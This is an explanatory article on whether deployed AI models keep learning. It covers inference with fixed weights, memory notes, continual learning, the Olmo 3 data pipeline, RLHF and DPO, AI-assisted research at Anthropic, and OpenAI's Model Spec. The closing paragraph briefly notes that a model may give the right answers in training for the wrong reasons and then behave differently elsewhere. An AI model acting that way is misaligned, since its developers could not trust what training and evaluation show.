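# Do Deployed AI Models Keep Learning After Training?

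## What separates training a language model from using it?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly computing which small piece of text is likely to come next. In the usual account, engineers train the model in advance on prepared data, adjust it with human preferences and practice tasks, and then serve it to the public with its internal numbers fixed. By this account, nothing a user types changes the model, however long it is in service.

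Much of this account is correct, but it combines several claims, and writers use "learning", "offline" and "online" to mean different things, so the claims are easier to assess one at a time.

### How training sets the weights

A model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. For Claude, Anthropic's model family, one token is about 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*. The network consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights and together written as θ, and a fixed recipe for combining them with the input tokens. Given some text x, the recipe and θ produce a probability for every token that could come next, so changing θ changes those probabilities.

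The weights begin as random numbers, and training improves them by gradient updates. Take the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and suppose for simplicity that "Canberra" is a single token. The network receives the first five words and gives "Canberra" a probability of, say, 0.40. The training program turns this into a loss, here the negative logarithm of the probability, which is about 0.92; a perfect prediction would have a loss of zero. It then works out, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved a little. The list of these slopes is the gradient, and the program moves every weight a small step against its slope:

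θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. After this step, the probability of "Canberra" might be 0.41. Real training averages the loss over a large batch of text before each step and takes many steps. Because the model uses the same weights for every topic, a step that improves its predictions on one text can worsen them on others. This causes catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities when it trains on new material.

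Pretraining, the first and largest stage, consists of such updates on an enormous body of text, where the right answer is always the actual next token. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a September 2026 model, lists its training data as public text from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data written by other models. Anthropic removed duplicates and filtered the data with classifiers. The model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which events are absent or scarce in its training data, is June 2026.

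A pretrained model continues documents and is not especially good at answering questions. Post-training is all the training that follows. Some of it trains the model to imitate good answers. Preference tuning trains the model towards answers that people, or models standing in for them, judge better, and its best-known form is RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Developers also have the model attempt tasks and train it on the resulting scores. All of these methods change θ, and they differ mainly in where the signal for the change comes from.

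During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them snapshots), which they can test, return to or release. A released model is normally one of many checkpoints.

### What happens at inference

Inference is the running of a trained model to produce output. If x is the input and y = (y_1, …, y_n) is the answer, the computer samples y from

p_θ(y|x) = p_θ(y_1|x) · p_θ(y_2|x, y_1) · … · p_θ(y_n|x, y_1, …, y_{n−1})

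one token at a time, adding each token to the input before it computes the next. θ is constant throughout. Ordinary inference has no right answer to compare the output with, hence no loss and no gradient, and no step of the procedure touches the weights.

Different answers to the same question are therefore poor evidence that a model has learned something. Sampling involves chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much, but Anthropic warns that identical inputs may give different outputs even at temperature zero. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each model ID refers to a fixed snapshot whose weights and configuration the company does not update, and a revised model gets a new ID. The surrounding request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can still change, which occasionally produces small differences in behaviour. Anthropic states that Claude Fable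 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards.

The context window is the maximum size of the input x. It covers all the text the model can take into account at once, including the answer in progress. Current flagship Claude models accept up to a million tokens, about three copies of *Moby-Dick* according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. A chat program resends everything in the window with every turn, so a conversation seems continuous although the weights retain nothing of it.

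### What becomes of a correction

Suppose a user asks for a letter to a supplier, and the model's draft offers payment within 30 days, a common term in business letters. The user replies that the firm pays within 60 days, and the model uses that figure in the next draft and in a second letter. In the notation above, the first draft came from p_θ(y|x) and the later ones from p_θ(y|x, c), where c is the text of the correction. Having "60 days" in the input makes "60" a likely token in the output. Researchers call this in-context learning, a change in behaviour that comes from the text in the current input.

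The next morning the user opens a new conversation and asks for another letter. The input no longer contains c and the weights haven't changed, so the draft may well say 30 days again. MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* describes this as normal for a deployed model, where something important that a user says today is gone when the next conversation starts. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that telling a model in a chat that it did well also has no effect on its weights, since RLHF happens before deployment.

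The outcome is different if the product stored a note, such as "the firm pays suppliers within 60 days", outside the model and places it in the input before the user's first message. The draft then comes from p_θ(y|s, x), where s is the note. The model appears to the user to remember, but its parameters θ have not changed.

Whether a note of the correction exists depends on the product and on chance. ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, wrote notes only during the conversation and relied on strong cues such as an explicit request to remember something, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*. Since April 2025, a background process has also compiled notes from past chats, but it does not keep every detail, so a correction made in passing can still be lost. Temporary Chats neither draw on memory nor add to it. A correction can even be lost within one conversation, because some programs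 replace the conversation with a summary when the context window nears its limit, and Anthropic acknowledges that the summary may omit details.

For a fixed architecture, a model's behaviour depends on its weights and its context. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) observes that experience can therefore influence later behaviour only through one of these two. A note in the context is available for the very next task and needs no training, but it takes up room in the context window and adds to the compute needed for every run. A change in the weights takes up no room in the window, but it requires a lot of compute to make and may harm performance on other tasks.

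### Continual learning

Continual learning means getting better through a sequence of experiences while keeping what was learned before. Where the weights do the learning, one can write it as

θ_{t+1} = U(θ_t, e_t)

where e_t is the new experience at step t (a corrected letter, a failed test, this month's news) and U is whatever procedure turns it into new weights. U need not be exotic. The software engineer Goedecke, in *What's so hard about continuous learning?*, notes that a company could simply keep running new user input through its existing training pipeline. The hard part is making the model better and not worse, with nobody supervising. The formula itself guarantees nothing on this point. An update that absorbs e_t and ruins everything else still has the form U(θ_t, e_t), but it is not continual learning in any useful sense.

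A wider definition appears in the CLE Team's *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. It adds a second quantity, s_t, for everything the system retains outside the weights, such as notes and reusable procedures:

(θ_{t+1}, s_{t+1}) = U(θ_t, s_t, e_t)

When the weights are frozen, θ_{t+1} equals θ_t and only s changes. The weights were frozen in the example of the letter to the supplier, so the system learned the firm's payment terms only under the wider definition of learning.

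Writers disagree about what counts as learning. Goedecke doesn't count notes, and compares them to the tattoos of the man in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and writes clues on his body. Transformer draws the same comparison and ties learning to changes in the weights. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, however, count in-context learning and memory features among the continual learning mechanisms already in wide use, and *Learning on the Job* (2026) applies the term in its subtitle to agents with frozen weights. The disagreement is partly about words, and someone who uses an AI assistant mostly cares whether it repeats a mistake. But it still matters whether the notes or the weights changed, because they have different limits and fail in different ways.

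A company can keep every released model fixed and still train the next one partly on what users did with the last, much as a textbook's fifth edition may correct errors that readers found in the fourth. Goedecke guesses that OpenAI does this, training in the background and occasionally releasing a new checkpoint. Inductive Bias' *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* calls frequent releases "release cadence, not continual learning", but that seems too sweeping as a general rule. If the new version starts from the old weights, the process fits θ_{t+1} = U(θ_t, e_t) with a long interval between steps. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), treats repeated post-training as a continual learning problem because each round can erode what earlier rounds established. A version trained from scratch fits the formula much less well, even if its training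 data includes users' conversations.

### Two meanings of offline and online

"Offline" can mean that a model trains on a dataset fixed before training begins, or that training takes place apart from deployment, so that use does not change the weights. Pretraining is offline in both senses. Reinforcement learning in a simulated codebase is not offline in the first sense, because it has no fixed dataset of answers. The current model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt and updates the weights, and the updated model makes the next attempt. This process can still be offline in the second sense, since it can finish before the model is deployed.

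"Online" is similarly ambiguous. It may mean on-policy (trained on the current model's own output) or live (updated during real use). *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) classifies supervised training as "offline" and reinforcement learning as "online", although all of its experiments run on benchmark data without live users. In *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), online learning means that an agent's weights change during deployment, over a stream of situations that each occur only once. The CLaaS system is live but not strictly on-policy, because it also stores past attempts and reuses them for later updates, so some of its training data can come from slightly older weights.

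"Leading models learn online" can therefore be true of how developers train the models, even if the models don't learn while customers use them. The relevant sense of "offline" for whether deployed models keep learning is "separate from deployment."

### The description in four claims

With the terms apart, the usual account comes down to four claims:

1. The weights are fixed in use.
2. The training pipeline is hand-built.
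3. Preference tuning shapes the model's behaviour.
4. The system does not learn from the world.

These claims can fail separately, and each needs different evidence. The best evidence that a model's weights are fixed is a commitment in the provider's documentation, such as the one Anthropic makes for its model IDs. If the model is downloadable, anyone can compare the files. Users' impressions that a model has improved or declined are weak evidence, because many things besides the weights can change. The claim also has to be checked for each product, since a service that retrains on live use refutes it only for that service.

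Developers' technical reports are the main source of evidence on how much of the data and task preparation is done by hand. The data Anthropic lists involved both human and automated work. People chose the sources and the filtering methods, but a crawler collected web pages, classifiers did some of the filtering, and other models wrote part of the text.

It is easy to confirm that preference tuning takes place. Anthropic says it trained Claude with RLHF, and its system card mentions paid workers who select preferred answers. It is harder to determine how much of a model's behaviour comes from this tuning. That requires comparing checkpoints from before and after the stage, or models trained with and without it, and separating the effect of the tuning from the effects of pretraining and of practice on tasks with checkable answers.

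Whether a language model learns from contact with the world depends partly on what counts as the world. A web page is a second-hand record of it. A simulated codebase returns real test results, but for software that nobody may ever use. A customer rejecting a draft is about as direct a contact as a language model gets. The evidence on where experience comes from and what it changes includes accounts of training and experiments such as *Continual Learning Exam*, which freezes the weights, lets agents keep their notes and gives them a series of related assignments that build on earlier work. Even with fixed weights, a system may learn through its notes, and the next version may learn from this one's conversations.

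## How is the training data chosen, and how much of that is done by hand?

Most developers publish little about how they train their commercial models, so it is hard to check whether people build the training pipelines by hand. An exception is Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 or 32 billion weights, which the Allen Institute for AI released together with the training data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe how they got from a web crawl to a finished model. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A stage called midtraining added 100 billion more, and a last stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens prepared the model for long inputs.

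### From web crawl to clean text

Most of the text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The Olmo team took 104 of its releases, with a cutoff at the end of 2024, and extracted the readable text from the page code, which gave 252.6 billion documents. Simple rules then removed pages from blocked spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, and pages full of symbols, repetition or stock spam phrases. A small language classifier kept only documents with English text. These steps removed about 85% of the documents, leaving 38.8 billion, before any step assessed how informative the text was.

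Much of the remaining text was duplicated because crawlers visit the same sites repeatedly. One program computed a short fingerprint of each document and kept one document per fingerprint, which left 12.8 billion documents. A second program looked for near-copies, such as the same article under two different page headers, and kept the most recent version of each, which left 9.8 billion. A third cut passages of 500 bytes or more that recurred across the collection, typically menus and footers. This removed 14% of the text but few whole documents, leaving 9.7 billion.

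Pages that many sites copy tend to be slightly better than average, so deduplication discards some information about quality. The team accepted this loss because a model gains little from a document after a handful of repetitions. They planned to reintroduce repetition later, but only for the best documents.

The institute's own crawler collected 238 million scientific PDFs. Text extraction left 160 million, deduplication left 156 million, a filter for personal information left 148 million, and a last set of rules left 108 million. The personal information filter needed human judgement because a conference paper and a bank statement may both contain a person's name and employer, but only the paper is meant for the public. Human annotators worked out which kinds of document and which details were a problem. Two of Google's Gemma 3 language models then applied the resulting scheme to the whole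 collection, using the first page or the first few thousand characters of each file.

The paper's figures are in documents up to this point and in tokens from here on. The table compares the cleaned pool with the mix the model trained on. The last column is the number of tokens in the mix divided by the number in the pool, so a figure above 1 means the model trained on some of the text more than once.

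| Source | Cleaned pool | Training mix | Share of mix | Mix ÷ pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Scientific PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% | 2.99 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% | 4.46 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.9% | 2.37 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% | 0.68 |
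| Total | 9.31 trillion | 5.93 trillion | 100% | 0.64 |

The same text can produce different token counts because each tokenizer splits it differently. *SwaFlow* (2026), a study of another type of language model, used the same mix with a different tokenizer and counted 6.35 trillion tokens. The released web data marks some repeated passages for removal, but its documentation doesn't explain how to remove them, so *SwaFlow* left them in. These passages occur in 14.3% of the documents but make up only 1.63% of the text.

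### Choosing the mixture

For Olmo 3, the team chose the amount of code and mathematics in the training mix mostly through experiments. One classifier sorted the web pages into 24 topics, and another gave each page a quality score. The team then divided each topic into 20 quality bands, which made 480 groups.

The positive examples used to train the quality classifier were question-and-answer and chat collections, including WildChat, a set of real users' conversations with ChatGPT. The negative examples were a sample of general web text. A high score therefore means that a page resembles a helpful answer, but the page may still be inaccurate.

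To find good proportions, Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models, each with 30 million weights and 3 billion tokens, and gave each one a different random mixture. They tested all of these models on a set of benchmark tasks and fitted a formula f_j for each task j, which predicts the task's score from the mixture. If w_i is the share of category i and there are m tasks, the best mixture is the one that minimises

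(1/m) Σ_j f_j(w), subject to w_i · B ≤ r · N_i

where B is the total budget of about 6 trillion tokens, N_i is the number of tokens available in the category, and r is the largest acceptable number of repetitions, roughly 4 to 7. The constraint prevents the search from filling the mix with endless copies of a small, excellent source.

The scores are in bits per byte, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model assigns to a reference answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. Lower scores are better. The measure suits tiny models because they often get no more answers right than chance but still differ in the probability they assign to the right answer.

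In a controlled comparison, the team trained models with 1 billion weights on two mixtures of web text, using about 100 billion tokens for each model (100 per weight). One mixture kept the topics in their natural proportions. The other used the optimised proportions, which contained far more science, mathematics and software. Models trained on the optimised mixture did better by 0.056 bits per byte on average and by 0.209 on the task that gained most. They did worse on 13 of the 54 tasks, but never by more than 0.035.

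For a 100-byte answer, a difference of 0.056 bits per byte adds up to 5.6 bits, which makes the right answer about 50 times as probable under the better model. But an answer of that length may have a tiny probability under both models, so we can't tell from this figure how many more questions the better model would get right. The search had also optimised for this type of score. When the team used benchmarks that emphasised mathematics or code instead, the search produced mixtures that favoured those subjects. The search finds a good mixture for whichever tests people choose.

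The final recipe also reflects when each dataset became available. The team's own web data was not ready for the first round, so they optimised the topics on an older dataset and expected the result to carry over. In the next round they fixed the ratio of web text to code at 75 to 25 and searched only over programming languages. The PDFs arrived last, and the team added them without revisiting the earlier decisions. Within each web topic, they then dropped the worst pages and repeated the best. In one example from the paper, they dropped the lowest 40% of pages and included the top 5% seven times.

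Newer work applies automatic selection to single documents. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), which presents small models meant to run on users' own devices, combines Olmo's web data with other public collections. Removing duplicates across these cut 11.6% of the tokens, mostly because several of the collections derive from Common Crawl. The developers then used small trained models to estimate how much each sample would improve the abilities they wanted, and selected samples on that basis. They acknowledge that if test questions have leaked into the pool, this method will favour them and make the model look better than it is.

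### Midtraining and synthetic data

Midtraining is a short stage between pretraining and post-training that uses less data than pretraining, selected more carefully. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens from a pool of 2.19 trillion. About 57 billion of them came from sources that the Olmo 3 paper labels as synthetic, meaning that a model or program generated much of the text. The pretraining mix consists of natural text, so synthetic data makes up only about 1% of the two stages together, nearly all of it in midtraining.

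The team held this material back for two reasons. A small dataset makes little difference among trillions of tokens, and question-and-answer text raises benchmark scores so much that it would have obscured the effects of everything else in the pretraining experiments.

The team built one of the synthetic sets from the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. They generated 100 similar problems from each, along with solutions in code and conversations about the solutions. For another set, they used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to turn discussions from academic sections of the forum Reddit into multiple-choice questions. They also wanted a set of rewritten mathematical web pages that other researchers had published, but it was generated with Meta's Llama models, and the Llama licence restricts how the set can be used. So they had Qwen3, an open Chinese model, generate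 a third set from the same kind of source.

Before admitting a dataset, the team usually continued training an existing checkpoint on 5 billion tokens of the candidate and 5 billion tokens of web text. They compared the result with a run on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. The Reddit questions raised the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 3 points over the web-only run. One synthetic subset of a collection called Nemotron was useful, but the team dropped the other four because they performed worse than natural text.

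For mathematics, the team tried 25 sources in 80 such runs and kept five. The MATH score rose by 13.2 points after training on problems derived from MATH, but this figure compares the checkpoint before and after the run, so some of the gain may come from the extra training rather than the new problems. A model would also be expected to improve on a benchmark after practising on variations of the benchmark's training problems. However, the score on a different test of school mathematics rose by 13.9 points, so the benefit was not confined to MATH. The team then tested the sources that passed together in five major rounds, training on complete 100-billion-token mixes and giving the resulting models some quick post-training to check that the gains lasted.

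### What a closed laboratory discloses

Anthropic publishes far less about Claude. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists the same broad sources and cleaning methods as the later card for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, follows website owners' instructions for crawlers and does not access pages that require a password or sign-in.

In the card's section on training data, Anthropic gives no token counts or shares for the different sources. It does not name the private datasets or the models that wrote the synthetic text, or explain what the classifiers select for. Synthetic text could be 1% of the mix, as in Olmo 3's first two stages, or half of it. Anthropic also does not mention customers' conversations in the section, but that is not evidence that it leaves them out. Readers can tell from the section that Anthropic's pipeline has the same kinds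 of steps as Olmo's, but not how Anthropic makes any particular choice.

### Who makes the choices

Some parts of the Olmo pipeline were built by hand. People decided what the model should be good at and which benchmarks would represent those abilities. They picked the sources, restricted the text to English, designed the filters, and set the budget that determined when pretraining would stop. They also decided not to bypass paywalls and to respect other companies' licences.

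Classifiers, not people, assigned topics and quality scores to the billions of documents, and small training runs largely settled how much of each topic to include. People wrote these procedures and could overrule them, but they couldn't have predicted the exact mixture. Language models also screened the PDFs and wrote the synthetic questions, but people decided what the models should do and tested whether the output was useful.

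AI systems now do much more than this at Anthropic. The company's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, more than 80% of the lines of code merged into production could be attributed to Claude. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic launched its programming agent, Claude Code. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its attribution has gaps and the remaining lines include automatically generated code that no person typed either. Its leaders' estimate of 90% or more also covers scripts and experimental code. In October, LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), which covered Anthropic's stock market filing, also gave a figure of 90%.

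These figures are for the company's code in general, not the training pipeline. They also measure who wrote the code, not who decided what it should do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* comes closer to the question by proposing to track how much of AI research and development AI itself performs. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, says that Claude "led" about 26% of this work at Anthropic in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated in more than 90% of the work, and did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

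Anthropic got these numbers by sampling about 15,000 model development tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorting them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. The second model may misjudge what Claude can do in the same ways as the first.

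METR, an independent evaluator, had unusual access to Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Globaia's summary, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes roughly 80% of the speedup to AI, with substantial uncertainty. It also concluded that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own.

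Anthropic's own tests also suggest that Claude is better at working toward a fixed goal than at choosing what to do next. When Anthropic asked Claude to speed up the training code for a small model, with the goal and the correctness checks set in advance, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. In another test, Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and had models propose a next step from the work up to that point. A Claude judge that could see how each session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step had been a good one, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic picked both sets by how well the researcher had done, so neither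 percentage shows how Claude would compare in ordinary work. Together they give little reason to think that Claude already chooses research directions better than the staff do.

"Human-directed" would be a more accurate term than "hand-built" for both Olmo 3 in 2025 and Anthropic's work in late 2026. "Hand-built" was only partly right for Olmo 3, and it describes Anthropic's work poorly.

### Why automation is not learning from use

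It would be easy to conclude that a model which helps to build its successor is learning on the job. But who does the work on a pipeline is a separate matter from where the pipeline's information comes from. Write a training run as

θ_new = P(D)

where D is the training data and P is the whole procedure that turns it into weights. Suppose that Claude wrote all of P and selected every document in D. The user who explained that the firm pays its suppliers within 60 days would still have no effect on θ_new unless that correction, or something derived from it, was in D. And the model that wrote the letter would keep its old weights in any case, since P produces a new set.

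The same is true of the Claude agents that work inside Anthropic. An agent may spend hours finding out why a training run keeps crashing, but as long as its weights are fixed, its findings remain only in the repaired code and any notes. The repair may improve the next model without that model learning anything about it.

Learning from use doesn't require automation either. A company's staff could read customers' complaints, write better answers by hand and train the next version on them. That would be slow, but the new version's weights would still reflect information from use.

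Some information from chatbot use reaches later models without anyone planning it. People post chatbots' answers on websites, crawlers collect the pages, and later models train on them. In Olmo 3, conversations with ChatGPT also helped to define what counts as a good web page, so the use of one company's product slightly influenced another organisation's model. But published answers aren't reliably marked as right or wrong, and crawlers never collect the corrections that users make in private. A developer who wants those corrections has to collect them deliberately, for instance by training on users' conversations.

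If AI systems can select the data, run the training and test the result with little human help, each new version takes less staff time, and the developer can produce new versions more often. The pipeline would still need a record of what happened while the model was in use.

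## How does preference tuning shape a model's behaviour?

Preference tuning suits qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as tact in a letter or the right amount of detail in an explanation. Researchers first used RLHF, its best-known form, to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games, and later to improve summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, which could continue a text but often failed to do what users asked, into InstructGPT. Most later chatbots were trained with some version of the same three steps.

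### From examples to a reward model

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. In the first step, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them using the same next-token loss as in pretraining. The dataset covered about 13,000 prompts.

People can usually compare two answers faster than they can write a better one. In the second step, the contractors therefore ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

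OpenAI used the comparisons to train a reward model. This is a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number, r, instead of probabilities for the next token. The Bradley–Terry model connects these scores to people's choices:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Suppose two drafts of the letter to a supplier score 1.2 and 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first draft is σ(1), or about 0.73. If the rater prefers it, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31, and the update moves the scores slightly further apart. If the rater chooses the other draft, the loss is about 1.31, and a larger update moves the scores closer together.

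The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Scores of −8.8 and −9.8 would give the same prediction as 1 and 0, so a reward model trained this way can rank two answers without indicating whether either is any good.

### Optimising against the reward model

The third step is reinforcement learning, for which InstructGPT used about 31,000 customer prompts and no new human labels. Lambert describes the usual loop in *Lecture 4* of a course on RLHF. The current model answers a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each answer. A frozen copy of the starting model computes the probability it would have assigned to the same tokens, and the program subtracts a penalty from the score where the two models differ. A fourth network estimates the expected score, and the program updates the current model's weights to make answers that beat the estimate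 more probable and the others less probable. For a model with 7 billion weights, the four networks together take up about 56 gigabytes before training starts.

The loop tries to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the starting model, and E is the average over prompts x and the answers y that π gives. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over those same answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge. The constant β sets the price of diverging. The best possible solution has a simple form:

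π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

For example, a prompt might have only two possible answers, which the starting model gives equally often. Their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. The formula multiplies the better answer's probability by e², about 7.39, and the other's by 1. After rescaling so that the two add up to 1, the better answer's probability is 7.39/8.39, or about 88%. This solution has an average reward of 0.88 and a penalty of 0.16, leaving 0.72. A model that always gave the better answer would have a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.35, leaving 0.65.

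Preference tuning therefore reweights answers that the starting model could already give, sometimes drastically. With β = 0.1, the top of the range Lambert gives as typical, the better answer's share would exceed 99.99%. An answer that the starting model gave once in a million times would rise to about 2% if it had a reward of 1 and all other answers had 0. But an answer with zero probability would stay at zero. In practice the limit is stricter, because the model trains on its own samples and an answer too rare to appear among them never receives a reward. Training on example answers written by people does not have this limitation.

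More than 96% of InstructGPT's post-training data was in English, yet it could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code. GPT-3 could do these things too, but it needed more careful prompting. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining.

The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them. Tuning for customers' prompts made InstructGPT worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning.

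### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the same objective does not need a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts by solving the formula for π* for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is impractical to compute, since it involves every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) cancels out of the difference. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss becomes

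−log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

At the start of training, the model π_θ equals the reference model π_ref, so it in effect predicts a 50% chance that a rater prefers the chosen response, y_w, to the rejected one, y_l. If β is 0.5 and training then doubles the probability of y_w and halves that of y_l, the prediction rises to two-thirds. The update is larger when the model in effect predicts that a rater would prefer y_l.

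DPO needs only two networks. It trains on a fixed set of comparisons, so it is offline in the first of the two senses, while RLHF trains on fresh answers from the current model. The two methods have the same ideal solution if the Bradley–Terry model is right, but in practice they can produce different models. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion weights, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as RLHF for sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

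### What InstructGPT achieved, and whose preferences it learned

In the main test, contractors compared answers to prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training. They preferred the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion weights, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the full-sized GPT-3. The small model was much better at doing what the prompt asked, although it contained no more knowledge than the large one.

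On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but did no better on tests of social bias.

The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. They agreed on about 73% of comparisons, and OpenAI usually collected only one person's opinion on each, which left many disagreements out of the data. A second group of contractors, who had produced no training data, liked InstructGPT about as much as the first group did. But both groups came from the same recruitment companies, so this is weak evidence about the wider public.

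OpenAI's researchers also influenced the preferences by writing the contractors' instructions and answering their questions in a shared chat room. They told contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. InstructGPT tended to hedge, giving several possible answers to a question with one fairly clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows.

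Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT, who were told that OpenAI might use their data for training. Some information from use therefore reached later weights. But this information consisted of the customers' requests, while contractors judged the answers without seeing the context. A contractor comparing two letters to a supplier might well prefer the more polished one, unable to know that it gave the wrong payment terms.

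### AI judges and current practice

A language model can replace the human rater. The developer gives it a prompt, two answers and a written principle, and asks which answer fits the principle better. The developer then uses its choices to train a reward model or for DPO, just as with human choices. People still choose the principle, but the model applies it to each pair of answers.

Olmo 3 uses this approach and a cheaper one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse answers for 125,000 of Olmo 3's DPO pairs from the output of 23 open models. Another 125,000 pairs had no judge. For each of these, the developers took one answer from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights and one from a version with 0.6 billion, and labelled the larger model's answer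 as preferred. A further 10,000 pairs covered longer conversations.

The leading companies give less detail. Anthropic says post-training aims to give Claude the values in its constitution, a document describing the character Anthropic wants it to have, but the company's short description of the process omits how much of the feedback comes from paid workers. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that instruction-following, safety limits, personality and the expression of uncertainty often need different training techniques.

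### The Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. Anyone can use it to check a model's behaviour against what OpenAI intended, whereas a set of comparisons records only what raters chose. OpenAI writes the Spec mainly for people to read, and usually aims it up to three months ahead of what its models currently do.

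Much of the document is about conflicts between instructions. Its "chain of command" gives each instruction a level of authority. Users and developers can change defaults, such as tone or length, but they cannot override hard rules, such as the refusal to help build a bomb.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The reason, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. The company also dropped most of the detailed style rules and, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), added guidance on using past conversations and memories to work out what a person wants. A model may take a particular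 point of view if the user asks for it, but not merely because the user seems to want to hear it.

The change is smaller than it looks from the new headings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the hierarchy of instructions essentially the same. Users can now override the guidance on controlling the side effects of a model's actions, and a new rule requires the model to treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation. Mowshowitz's main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help where the values conflict, which is where a written document would be most useful.

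OpenAI's Model Spec changes a model's weights only once OpenAI turns it into training data and scores. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Training may lag behind the document or accidentally teach the opposite, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently elsewhere.

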